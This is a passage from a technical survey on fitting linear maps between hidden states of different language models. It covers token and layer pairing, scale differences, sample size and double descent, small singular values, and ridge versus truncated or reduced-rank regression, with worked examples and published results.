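| red | 14 | purred | 14 |
| . | 15 | . | 15 |

The pair for "pur" is imperfect because the word could still become "purple" or "purchase" at that point, whereas the paired state already reflects the full word. If the source model splits the word, the map has to predict a state that depends on letters the source has not yet processed. If the target model splits it, the map has to turn one source state into two different target states, and can at best predict something in between. Both cases add error that no W can remove. Keeping only pairs that end at the same character would avoid most of this error but leave fewer pairs.

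The pairing also depends on which model's tokens the search starts from. If it starts from the model that keeps "purred" whole, the rule pairs "purred" with "red" and never uses "pur". Gorbett and Jana describe starting from the target's tokens in their main text but from the source's in their appendix.

### Choosing one layer in each model

The simplest rule is equal relative depth, which pairs layers that are the same fraction of the way through their models. With 28 layers in the source and 32 in the target, source layer 14 goes with target layer 16. Sadeghi and Becker used layers about 44% of the way through, which meant layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. They chose this depth in advance, and a sweep over ten depths showed that probes at this depth worked almost as well as probes at the best layer. The sweep does not show whether other pairings would have given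 better maps.

Gorbett and Jana also paired layers at equal relative depth in the earlier tests, where their maps failed before the last layers. One block before the end, accuracy was still 67% from Qwen to Llama but 0% from Llama to Qwen. However, they decoded every mapped state with the target's output head, which would probably decode even the target's own middle-layer states badly. The failures are therefore weak evidence against mapping middle layers.

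Chen and colleagues chose which layers to match from the data, using canonical correlation. This method finds a direction a in the source space and a direction c in the target space such that the components Xa and Yc of the centred states are as correlated as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Their variant, SVCCA, first reduces each set of states to its strongest singular directions, so that noise in the weak directions has less influence. The score for a pair of layers is the average of the resulting correlations. Rotating or stretching either space after the reduction doesn't change the score, so it is suitable for models with arbitrary axes.

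They fixed a layer in the smaller model and took the layer of the larger one with the highest score. The result was close to equal relative depth, but not identical:

| Smaller model and layer | Layer chosen in the larger model | Layer at equal relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, layer 3 | Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 6 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | GPT-2 medium, layer 10 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 33 | 32 |

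SVCCA gives equal weight to every direction it keeps, while squared error gives more weight to directions in which the target states vary more. The layer with the highest SVCCA score therefore may not give the most accurate map. The closed-form solution takes little compute, so researchers can also fit a map from every candidate source layer and compare the held-out R² for the chosen target layer.

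### Many source layers for each target layer

Information from one source layer may be spread over several target layers, or the reverse. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* sketches a map in which every source layer contributes to every target layer:

y_l = Σ x_i A_{i,l} + b_l

Here x_i is the state at source layer i, y_l is the state at target layer l, and each pair of layers has its own matrix A_{i,l}. The researchers did not train this version because of the resources it would require. Between Llama 8B and Gemma 9B, it would need 1,344 matrices with about 20 billion entries in total, more than either model has parameters.

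In October 2026, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues presented MATCHA, a method that needs fewer computational resources, in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. For each input, MATCHA computes a weight for each pair of source and target layers, and the weights for each target layer sum to 1. It mixes the source layers' states using these weights, then applies a single matrix shared by all layers, followed by a small nonlinear network. Because the weights depend on the input, MATCHA is not a linear map, and the researchers trained it by gradient descent.

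The study used prompts from LIMA, a small collection of varied instructions, with 1,030 examples for training and validation and 300 for testing. Each prompt was formatted as a chat, and the last token's hidden state was recorded at every layer. Seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, formed 42 ordered pairs.

The table shows how often the true target state was the one closest to the mapped state. The paper labels the groups by model size but assigns pairs to them by number of layers.

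| Method | Same number of layers | Source has more | Source has fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 83% | 85% | 81% |
| Equal relative depth, otherwise like MATCHA | 73% | 76% | 69% |
| Source's last layers matched to the target's layers | 72% | 76% | – |
| Fixed mixture based on layer similarity | 54% | 63% | 57% |
| Command-V: equal relative depth, separate linear regressions | 54% | 62% | 63% |
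| Hierarchical optimal transport | 3% | 4% | 4% |

Optimal transport, the weakest method here, matches features and layers by minimising a total matching cost. Command-V pairs the same layers as the equal-depth version of MATCHA, so the difference in their results comes from how they convert the states. Command-V fits each regression on about 1,000 prompts, which is less than the width of any of the models, so the regressions have no unique solution.

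MATCHA's weights mostly follow equal relative depth, but each target layer draws on a band of neighbouring source layers. Sudakov and colleagues conclude that the correspondence between models is inherently many-to-many, though one of their comparisons makes this less clear. They measured how much a state's five nearest neighbours before mapping overlap with its five nearest afterwards. Averaged over all pairs, the overlap score was 0.42 for MATCHA, about 0.39 for equal relative depth, and 0.37 and 0.34 for two versions of MATCHA that mixed layers with the same weights for every input. Mixing layers therefore didn't improve the score by itself, and the benefit seems to depend on adjusting the mixture to each input, which a single matrix W can't do.

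The gains were also smaller in practical use. Sudakov and colleagues trained probes on the target model to detect wrong answers to trivia questions, then applied them to states mapped from the source model. With MATCHA, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen correct one 66 to 69% of the time, compared with 65 to 66% for equal relative depth and 50% for guessing. Optimal transport reached 64 to 65%, although it almost never identified the right state. Equal relative depth remains a reasonable starting point for a single linear map.

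### Differences in scale

The norm of a hidden state is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, typical norms were about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. An error of 1% of the norm is 0.1 in LLaMA and 400 in Gemma, which makes Gemma's squared error 16 million times as large. Raw squared errors therefore can't be compared across target models, whereas R² is unaffected by scale.

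Rescaling the states does not make a plain least-squares map more accurate. If we divide all source states by s and all target states by t, the fitted matrix becomes (s/t)W, and the predictions are the same once we convert them back. To map a steering vector between the original spaces, we multiply the fitted matrix by t/s to undo the scaling. For LLaMA to Gemma, with the norms above, omitting this factor would make the mapped vector 4,000 times too short.

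Subtracting each model's mean state removes the constant offset between the models. It doesn't change which directions the states vary along, or how much they vary in one direction relative to another. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation changes both. The fitted map still makes the same predictions if the least-squares solution is unique, but if there are many solutions, this scaling can change which one has the smallest norm.

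Scale also matters when a fit penalises the size of W, and when one training run covers several layers. Sudakov and colleagues standardised each layer so that layers with large states would not dominate training. They used one mean and one standard deviation per layer, pooled over all coordinates, so this did not centre each coordinate separately. Chen and colleagues did not normalise the states.

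Rescaling also does not correct the shrinkage caused by least squares. *Cross-lingual Word Analogies using Linear Transformations between Semantic Spaces (2018)* notes that mapped word vectors vary less than the real target vectors and so lie closer together. If the fit includes a constant term, the variance of its predictions on the fitting data is R² times that of the target states, so a map with an R² of 0.5 produces states with half the variance of the targets.

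### How many pairs, and how many texts

Published sample sizes differ by a factor of tens of thousands:

| Study | Texts | Pairs per layer match |
|---|---|---|
| Sudakov and colleagues | about 1,000 prompts | about 1,000 |
| Dong and colleagues | 2,000 Wikipedia examples | not stated |
| Sadeghi and Becker | 6,400 sentences | 12,800 |
| Gorbett and Jana | 4,000 exam questions | about 1.55 million |
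| Chen and colleagues | 180,000 web texts | up to 92 million |

The token count for Chen and colleagues is the number of texts times the maximum length of 512 tokens. For the Gemma models, they used 128 tokens per text, which gives at most 23 million tokens.

Large token counts overstate the amount of information in the data, because tokens from one text share a topic, a style and much of their preceding context. If the map makes an error on one token of a chemistry question, it will probably make a similar error on the next. Another 400 tokens from the same question therefore add less information than 400 tokens from different questions.

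A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If each text supplies m tokens and the relevant quantities have a correlation of ρ between tokens of the same text, then n tokens are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Gorbett and Jana have about 390 tokens per question. If ρ were 0.1, their 1.55 million pairs would be worth about 39,000 independent ones, and if it were 0.01, about 320,000. The true correlation is unknown and will differ between directions, since topic changes slowly within a text while grammar changes from word to word. The same applies to Sadeghi and Becker's 12,800 texts, because half of them are the beginnings of the other half.

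Gorbett and Jana also varied the sample size for a map from an OLMo model to Llama 3 8B. The error on test data fell quickly between 100 and 1,000 samples and then levelled off, while the training error kept rising up to 6,000. They attribute the rise to overfitting, but overfitting normally makes the training error too low. We would expect the training error to rise when a map of fixed size has to fit more data.

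Dependence between tokens also affects how to split the data into fitting and test sets. If we split it token by token, many test tokens will have close neighbours in the fitting set, and the map will look more accurate than it is on new text. Splitting by whole texts avoids this, as long as shortened copies of a text stay in the same set as the original.

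## What happens when there are fewer pairs than dimensions?

With fewer pairs than source dimensions, the data cannot determine a unique map. X has n rows, so its rank is at most n. XᵀX has the same rank as X but is a d_A × d_A matrix, so when n is below d_A it has no inverse and the formula (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY is undefined. A fit with a constant term needs one more pair, because subtracting the mean lowers the maximum rank to n − 1.

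Suppose the only pair has source state (1, 1) and target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly, and the pseudo-inverse returns the solution with the smallest norm, (1, 1), which maps the steering vector (1, 0) to 1. The weights (2, 0) and (101, −99) fit equally well but map the steering vector to 2 and 101, and nothing in the data favors any of these answers.

The same thing happens with real models. With 2,000 linearly independent source states of width 4,096, each target coordinate has 4,096 weights but only 2,000 equations. Some set of weights therefore fits any target values exactly, and those weights can vary in 2,096 dimensions without changing the fit.

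### What the smallest map does to a new direction

If the n source states are linearly independent, we can also write the pseudo-inverse as Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, which only requires inverting an n by n matrix. The map then sends a new vector v, written as a row, to

vW = vXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y

The product vXᵀ contains the dot products of v with the source states, and (XXᵀ)⁻¹ converts them into weights for the target states. The result is therefore a weighted sum of the n target states in the sample. If v is perpendicular to every source state, the result is zero.

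Any other v splits into a weighted sum of the source states and a part perpendicular to all of them. The map drops the perpendicular part, so even if the true relationship were exactly linear and noise-free, the map would correctly transform only the weighted sum.

A random direction projected onto an n-dimensional subspace keeps n/d_A of its squared length on average. For any d_A perpendicular axes of length 1, the squared lengths of the projections add up to n. If the axes are randomly oriented, each projection has the same expected squared length, so that expected value is n/d_A. With 2,000 states in 4,096 dimensions, this is 49%, and the share for any single random direction will nearly always be within three percentage points of that. The projection is about 70% as long as the original vector.

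We can compute the share directly for a particular steering vector v. If the columns of V_r are the directions v_i with non-zero singular values, the share is ‖vV_r‖²/‖v‖². This takes very little computation and doesn't involve the target model.

Unlike a random direction, a steering vector can lie entirely within the span of the rows of X. A common type of steering vector is the average of one group of states minus the average of another, which is a weighted sum of those states. If those states are among the rows of X and the map fits every pair exactly, the map sends the steering vector to the same difference of averages in the target model, which is the vector we would have computed there directly. This holds however the two models are related, so a successful transfer would not be evidence that they share any structure. Huang and colleagues fitted their maps on the texts that defined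 the steering vector. This design has the problem whenever the texts supply fewer states than the source model has dimensions. Fitting on separate neutral text avoids it.

### A perfect fit is no evidence of a relationship

Suppose we shuffle the rows of Y, so that the source state for a recipe is paired with the target state for a football report. If n is below d_A and the source states are linearly independent, a map still fits every pair exactly. The same is true if we replace Y with random numbers. Training error is zero in all these cases, so we can't use it to judge whether the models have anything in common.

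Some of this effect remains when n is larger than d_A. If the target states are unrelated to the source states, a fit with a constant term still has an average training R² of d_A/(n − 1). For a source of width 4,096, that is 32% with 12,800 pairs and 0.3% with 1.55 million.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result about scores that measure the similarity of two sets of hidden states. Let s(X, Z) be any score that stays the same when we multiply X by an invertible matrix. If X₁ and X₂ have the same width and both have n rows (one per input) and rank n, then s(X₁, Z) = s(X₂, Z) for every Z. A trained network's hidden states therefore get the same score as a table of random numbers of the same size, if there are at least as many dimensions as inputs and both have rank n.

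To prove this, we can add rows to X₁, perpendicular to the existing ones, until it becomes a square invertible matrix S₁, and do the same for X₂ to get S₂. Then A = S₁⁻¹S₂ is invertible and satisfies X₁A = X₂. Multiplying by A doesn't change the score, so X₁ and X₂ must have the same score.

The theorem covers canonical correlation and the training R² of a least-squares map, which stays the same when we multiply the source states by an invertible matrix. SVCCA, the variant of canonical correlation that Chen and colleagues used to match layers, partly avoids the problem because it first discards the weak directions. Kornblith and colleagues recommend scores that ignore only rotations and overall scale. They chose centred kernel alignment, which measures how far inputs with similar states in one model also have similar states in the other and remains informative with few inputs.

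Canonical correlation can work well when there is enough data. One test used 75,804 tokens and ten translation models that differed only in their random starting weights. For a given sublayer of one model, the sublayer of another model with the highest average correlation was the matching one 85 to 95% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer the states were recorded.

### The error peak near n = d

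With the pseudo-inverse, adding pairs can increase the error on new inputs. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, simulated a regression with 1,000 input dimensions and a little noise. As samples were added, the test error first fell, then rose to a sharp peak at 1,000 samples, and then fell again.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give exact formulas for this curve. Assume that the d source coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and that a single target coordinate equals xw₀ plus independent Gaussian noise with variance s². No map can avoid an average squared error of s² on new inputs. The expected additional error is

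s² d/(n − d − 1) if n is at least d + 2

‖w₀‖²(1 − n/d) + s² n/(d − n − 1) if n is at most d − 2

and it is infinite for the three values in between. For d = 4,096, the first formula gives about 10s² at 4,500 pairs, 1.0s² at 8,192 and 0.11s² at 40,960. Having slightly more pairs than dimensions is therefore not nearly enough.

The first term of the second formula is the bias, the error from directions absent from the data. It shrinks steadily as n grows. The other term is the variance, which comes mainly from fitting noise and grows as n approaches d.

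Suppose that the best possible linear map would explain 70% of the variance of a target coordinate. If we scale that variance to 1, ‖w₀‖² is 0.7 and s² is 0.3, and for d = 4,096 the formulas give:

| Pairs | Error from missing directions | Error from fitted noise | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 0.02 | 12.6 | −11.9 |
| 4,500 | 0 | 3.05 | −2.35 |
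| 8,192 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 12,800 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 40,960 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

A negative R² means the map predicts worse than the mean target state would. Below the peak, R² is highest at about 1,400 pairs, where it reaches 0.08. Someone with 1,400 pairs would need about 6,100 to do better.

The peak occurs because exactly one map fits all the pairs when n equals d. That map has to fit the noise as well as the signal, which usually takes very large weights. With far fewer pairs, many maps fit, and the smallest of them can fit the noise with modest weights.

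When n is close to d, a new state lies almost entirely within the span of the earlier ones. On average, only d − n of its squared length, d, falls outside. The new state therefore adds a direction that the data barely cover. This direction has a tiny singular value, and the pseudo-inverse divides the noise by that value. Nakkiran illustrates this with d − 1 states of length d, each along its own axis, so that every non-zero singular value is d. Adding one ordinary random state brings the smallest down to around 1 or less. When n is far below d, random states are nearly perpendicular, so no non-zero singular value is tiny.

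Researchers knew about this peak long before it became popular in deep learning as "double descent". *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) credits Opper and colleagues with an early theoretical account and Duin with the first demonstration on real data, which used a classifier based on the pseudo-inverse.

### How far the formulas apply to hidden states

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which restates the theory, warns that the standard result describes inputs that vary equally in every direction. Hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. This makes no difference above the peak, because stretching the source space changes W but not the least-squares predictions. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) confirms that the error in this range approaches the same limit however the variance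 is distributed across directions, provided that no direction has almost none. It also shows that, for inputs with equal variance in all directions, a well-tuned ridge penalty beats the plain pseudo-inverse at every sample size.

The assumptions about noise are more doubtful. Some of a linear map's error comes from curvature in the relationship between the models. This error depends on the source state, so it isn't independent noise. According to Nakkiran, the bias can then also grow with the number of samples. Tokens from the same text aren't independent either. They can still raise the rank of X, so 50 texts of 100 tokens each might span all 4,096 dimensions, but the resulting map could be much less accurate than the formula gives for 5,000 independent pairs.

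Below the peak, the distribution of the variance matters a great deal. In the extreme case, all the source states lie in a 100-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space. The formulas then apply with d = 100, so the peak is at about 100 pairs, and 1,000 pairs are plenty. The map is still undetermined in the other 3,996 dimensions, but no source state has a component there.

Hastie and colleagues analyse a less extreme version, in which the inputs vary strongly along a few directions and weakly along all the others. If the true weights lie along the strong directions, the error can keep falling as the number of dimensions grows far beyond the number of samples. When dimensions greatly outnumber samples, adding a ridge penalty does not improve on the smallest solution. In their model, each added coordinate carries more information about the strong directions, which helps explain why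 the error falls. If the true weights are spread evenly over all directions, the error behaves much as it does for inputs with equal variance in every direction.

An experiment within a single model also shows that very different matrices can work about equally well. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trains matrices that translate states between layers of GPT-2 small. Cutting the learned part of a full matrix down to rank 64 increased the error in the final output probabilities by 54%. But a matrix trained at rank 64 from the start had an error within 7% of the full one's, so it was a different solution rather than a compressed copy. The paper's explanation is that two such matrices need to agree only on the states the model produces, and only in ways that affect the output. Comparing two fitted maps entry by entry is therefore a poor test of whether they do the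 same thing.

### Published maps from small samples

Dong and colleagues fitted the CONTRANS maps on 2,000 Wikipedia examples, which may have supplied one hidden state each or one per token. They computed concept vectors from last tokens, which suggests one state per example. Their derivation uses (XᵀX)⁻¹, which requires at least as many states as dimensions and so suggests one per token. But their final formula, VΣ⁻¹UᵀY, would also run on 2,000 states without an error. A compact SVD of those states returns at most 2,000 singular values, normally all above zero, and the formula gives the least-squares solution with the smallest norm.

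If they used one state per example, a random direction in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model would lose about half its squared length. If each example supplied 30 tokens, there would be 60,000 pairs, and the noise term for independent pairs would be only 0.07s². Their successful transfers are consistent with either case, since a concept vector may lie mostly in directions that 2,000 states already cover. They also fitted every map on base models but took their main truthfulness and fairness vectors from instruction-tuned ones. The Wikipedia sample may not cover directions well if they matter mainly after tuning.

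Command-V, one of the methods Sudakov and colleagues compared, used about 1,000 prompts, so it was certainly below the peak. With a source width of 4,096, the fit would keep only about 24% of a random direction's squared length. Yet the mapped state was closest to the correct target state more than half the time. All the states came from the last token of a prompt in chat format, so they probably varied mainly in a limited number of directions.

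Sadeghi and Becker had 12,800 pairs, about three times the width of LLaMA. If the pairs were independent, plain least squares would add 0.47s² to the error. If the shortened copies of their sentences added no new information, there would effectively be only 6,400 pairs, and the added error would be 1.8s². Unless a penalty on W reduced this error, their held-out R² of 48 to 70% may understate how well a linear map could do with more data.

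### An affine map from 140 pairs

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, report good results from a far smaller sample. They fine-tuned language models to detect when someone had added a steering vector to their hidden states. To study how the detection works in Gemma 2 9B, they added concept vectors at layer 28 and measured how the hidden state at layer 41 changed. They fitted an affine map from the vector to the change by ordinary least squares, using 140 concepts. On 28 other concepts, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction. Predicting the change by multiplying the vector by a single number gave 0.44.

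At a width of 3,584, the matrix has about 12.8 million entries, and 140 pairs leave almost all of them undetermined. A random direction would keep less than 4% of its squared length when projected onto the span of the training vectors. Even if the map were otherwise a perfect rotation, its prediction would have a cosine of only about 0.2 with the truth. The held-out vectors must therefore have overlapped with the training vectors far more than random ones would, or the changes at layer 41 must have had a lot in common.

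The concept vectors probably all share a component, because each is the hidden state for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, minus the same average over 152 everyday words. Many held-out concepts probably also had close relatives among the 140. The concepts used to fine-tune the model included 25 emotions and 25 animals, and the 140 may have come from the same mix.

The changes at layer 41 also pointed in similar directions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that the changes for 18 held-out concepts had a cosine of about 0.75 with the average change over the training concepts. Predicting that average every time should therefore score about 0.75, but they report only 0.31 for a model that predicts a constant. The two figures may use different held-out concepts, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The 0.31 may instead come from the constant b of the full affine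 map, which need not point along the average change. If 0.75 is the right baseline, the matrix improved the cosine by only about 0.10.

They also added the predicted change directly at layer 41, and the model reported an injection with a probability of 0.503, compared with 0.502 under ordinary steering and 0.326 with the original vector. This confirms that the prediction has the right effect on the model's answer. But they also say that detection depends on the direction the changes share, so adding the average change might have worked nearly as well.

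Both layers belong to the same model, and the state at layer 41 is the state at layer 28 plus the updates in between. Two separate models have no such connection, so the result doesn't show that 140 pairs would be enough to map between them.

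## What do small singular values do to the map, and how do ridge and truncation help?

Having more pairs than dimensions makes the least-squares map unique, but the map can still be very inaccurate along weak directions, where the source states barely vary. With n centred pairs, σ_i² is about n times the variance of the source states along v_i. Doubling n therefore halves the expected squared error along every direction, but the ratios of the errors between directions stay the same. If the variance is 10,000 times smaller along one direction than along another, the map needs 10,000 times as many pairs to be equally accurate there.

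### How unevenly hidden states vary

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, recorded the hidden states of English nouns, verbs and adjectives in full sentences. They counted how many principal components (the directions v_i of the centred states) were needed to account for a given share of the variance. The table shows their counts for the middle layer of five models.

| Model | Width | 50% of variance | 70% | 90% |
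|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 310 | 896 | 2,279 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 240 | 727 | 2,051 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 8 | 130 | 794 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In Llama, the weaker half of the directions holds 10% of the variance. The strongest 240 directions have, on average, about 43 times the variance of those in the weaker half, and the very weakest must lie well below the weaker half's average. *Spectral Lens* (2026) describes this kind of decay with a power law, in which the variance of the j-th strongest direction is proportional to j^−α. If α were 1, the thousandth direction would have a thousandth of the variance of the first.

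The imbalance may get worse as models get larger. *SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) collected hidden states from about 1,700 pretrained vision models and compared larger and smaller models of the same family. The larger models used more directions, but a few dominant directions held a larger share of the variance.

Small samples can exaggerate how many singular values are near zero. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the singular values of Qwen and Llama states fall to nearly zero after 50 to 140 dimensions, and concludes that most of the space is inert. But it used only 200 prompts. If each prompt supplied one state, the centred states could span at most 199 dimensions, whatever the model. The paper also counted only singular values of the covariance matrix above 0.01. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance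 per coordinate of roughly 0.01 in a Llama model, so many ordinary directions would fall below that cutoff.

### Outlier coordinates and massive activations

In Pythia and Qwen2.5, a single direction accounts for over 90% of the variance because a few coordinates take very large values. Li and Subramani found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

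Researchers call these values massive activations. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, appear at a single token position, and hardly change from one input to another. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a few early feed-forward blocks. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the large values persist through the middle of the network. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from the older category of outlier features, coordinates that are unusually large across many tokens.

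The largest activations vary greatly among recent models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 models. In 20 of them, at least one coordinate exceeded 100 and was also more than 1,000 times the median coordinate of the same token. The largest values were about 950 in Qwen3.5 9B, 43,000 in gpt-oss-20b and 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B. Model size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Gemma 3 4B reached 246,000. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that avoided the usual outliers because its developers used a different optimiser.

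One such token is enough to dominate the singular values. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on this effect for the states of a single text. Let M be the squared norm of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared norms of the others. The largest squared singular value is at least M, so the strongest direction holds at least M/(M + R) of the sum of the squared singular values. If a text has 100 tokens and the first state is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 99.99%. To test the cause, they removed one early update to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The token's norm then stayed within twice that of the others, and a single direction no longer dominated.

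This seems to conflict with the 2,051 components that Li and Subramani counted in Llama. The likely explanation is that Llama's tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of every text, and the massive activation occurs at that marker. Li and Subramani recorded only ordinary words, so they would have missed it. The tokenizers of Pythia and Qwen2.5 add no marker by default, so the massive activation probably occurs at the first word of a sentence instead.

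If these states stay in the sample, least squares fits the outlier direction very closely, but that fit describes the first token and may be wrong for ordinary text. Centring barely helps, because when 1% of the states are outliers, subtracting the mean shortens them by only about 1%. It is better to leave out the first token of every text, whether or not it is a special marker.

### One example, three methods

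Suppose the true map is the identity and the source states have singular values 10 and 0.1. Let X = diag(10, 0.1), the matrix with these two numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An error of 0.1 on each diagonal entry of the target gives Y = diag(10.1, 0.2). We can fit W in three ways:

| Method | Fitted map | Where it sends the vector (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain least squares | diag(1.01, 2) | (1.01, 2) |
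| Ridge with λ = 0.01 | about diag(1.01, 1) | (1.01, 1) |
| Truncation | diag(1.01, 0) | (1.01, 0) |

All three methods are accurate along the strong direction. Along the weak direction, least squares divides 0.2 by 0.1 and gets 2, twice the true value. Truncation treats the singular value of 0.1 as zero, so it discards the direction along with its noise. Ridge regression halves the least-squares answer and gets 1, the true value.

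Ridge gave the exact weight by luck. If the target had no error along the weak direction, ridge would give 0.5 and least squares would give the correct weight. If the error were −0.1, all three methods would give 0. Averaged over target errors of +0.1 and −0.1, the squared error in this weight is 1 for least squares, 1 for truncation and 0.5 for ridge. Ridge is therefore the best choice on average here, even though it usually doesn't give the exact weight.

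### Where the ridge factor comes from

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the size of W to the squared error:

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

As with plain least squares, the problem separates by source direction. With c_i = v_iᵀW as before, we minimise

‖σ_i c_i − u_iᵀY‖² + λ‖c_i‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (σ_i² + λ)c_i = σ_i u_iᵀY, and therefore

c_i = [σ_i² / (σ_i² + λ)] × u_iᵀY / σ_i

The last part is the least-squares answer, so ridge multiplies it by σ_i²/(σ_i² + λ). In matrix form, W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. The inverse exists whenever λ is positive, even with fewer pairs than dimensions. We don't need to penalize the constant b, so we centre both sets of states, fit W, and compute b from the means as before.

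Truncation also multiplies each least-squares answer by a factor, but the factor is always 1 or 0. The table compares ridge with truncation that cuts off at σ² = λ.

| σ²/λ | Ridge factor | Truncation factor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

With truncation, a small change in the data can move a singular value across the cut-off and change the map abruptly. Ridge avoids these jumps and also limits how much the fit can amplify noise. Least squares multiplies noise by 1/σ_i, which grows without limit as σ_i shrinks, whereas ridge multiplies it by σ_i/(σ_i² + λ), which never exceeds 1/(2√λ).

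How much shrinkage is best depends on the noise. Suppose the noise has variance s² in each of the d_B target coordinates, and let c_i now stand for the true row. If we multiply the least-squares answer by a factor f, the expected squared error is

(1 − f)²‖c_i‖² + f² d_B s²/σ_i²

The first term is the error from shrinking the true signal, and the second is the noise that remains. The best f is the ridge factor with λ = d_B s²/‖c_i‖². In the example, the noise along each direction affects only one target coordinate and has a typical size of 0.1, so λ = 0.01, the value we used. With a single λ for all directions, ridge can be ideal only if the true map sends all source directions of length 1 to target vectors of equal length.

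The shrinkage also affects mapped steering vectors. Rescaling a mapped vector can restore its length but not its direction, because ridge shrinks the components along weak directions more than the others.

### Choosing λ

In practice, researchers don't know s² or the true map, so they choose λ by testing. They fit a map for each of several values, often spaced by factors of ten, and keep the value that gives the smallest error on texts left out of the fit. Trying many values takes little extra computation, since one SVD of X works for all of them. Sadeghi and Becker set aside 3,200 neutral texts to choose λ.

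Held-out prediction is a poor guide to the weak directions, though, because even a large error in the map along them hardly changes the predictions. In the example, doubling the second weight changes the prediction by only 0.1, for states of length up to 10. A λ that works well for predicting text may therefore be too small for a steering vector that points partly along weak directions. If the same concept vectors are available in both models, a more direct test would be to compare the mapped vectors with the target model's own.

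The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the source states. If we multiply X by 10, every σ_i² grows by a factor of 100, and λ must grow by the same factor to have the same effect. In Sadeghi and Becker's measurements, Gemma's states had roughly 500,000 times the variance of Llama's. With the same number of pairs, a λ that halves an average direction in Llama would shrink an average direction in Gemma by about 0.0002%. A λ suited to Gemma would shrink a map from Llama almost to zero. The effect of λ also depends on the number of pairs, n, because σ_i² grows in proportion to n.

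It's more useful to express λ as a multiple of the average σ_i². *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) sets λ to 0.01 times this average instead of searching for a value.

Massive activations can distort a rule that sets λ to a fixed fraction of the average variance. If the variance is spread evenly, a λ of 0.01 times the average shrinks every direction by about 1%. But if one direction out of 4,096 holds 99% of the variance and the others share the rest evenly, each of the others has only about a hundredth of the average, and the same rule cuts them roughly in half. This is another reason to remove first tokens before fitting.

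### Truncating the source or limiting the rank of the map

Truncation fits the map using only the k source directions with the largest singular values. This choice doesn't depend on the target model, so truncation can discard directions that matter for predicting the target's hidden states. A common rule is to keep enough directions to account for 90% of the variance, which in the middle layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B would be just one. Yet Li and Subramani found that linear classifiers could identify the grammatical form of English words, such as singular or plural, with roughly 90% accuracy or more throughout the layers of the models they studied. Most of that information must lie in directions that the rule would discard.

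Reduced-rank regression instead finds the best map W with rank at most k. Because the limit applies to W and not to the source data, the map can use a low-variance source direction that predicts the target well. Suppose one source coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to the target, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and determines the target completely. With k = 1, truncating the source discards the second coordinate, but reduced-rank regression keeps it and predicts the target exactly.

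This problem also has a closed-form solution. Let W_LS be the least-squares map. Because its leftover errors are perpendicular to the columns of X, any other map W satisfies

‖XW − Y‖² = ‖XW − XW_LS‖² + a constant

We therefore need the best approximation of rank k to the fitted values XW_LS, and the SVD provides it. If the columns of V_k are the first k right singular vectors of XW_LS, the answer is

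W_k = W_LS V_k V_kᵀ

as Csiszárik and colleagues also state. The map first predicts the whole target state, then keeps only the k target directions in which the predictions vary most. From Llama 8B to Gemma 9B, a map of rank 100 has about 758,000 free numbers, compared with 14.7 million for the full matrix.

Limiting the map's rank does not specifically protect against small singular values. If the noise is equal in all target directions, keeping only k of them removes the same share of the noise from every row c_i, so the weak source directions remain the least accurate. Combining the rank limit with a ridge penalty deals with both problems.

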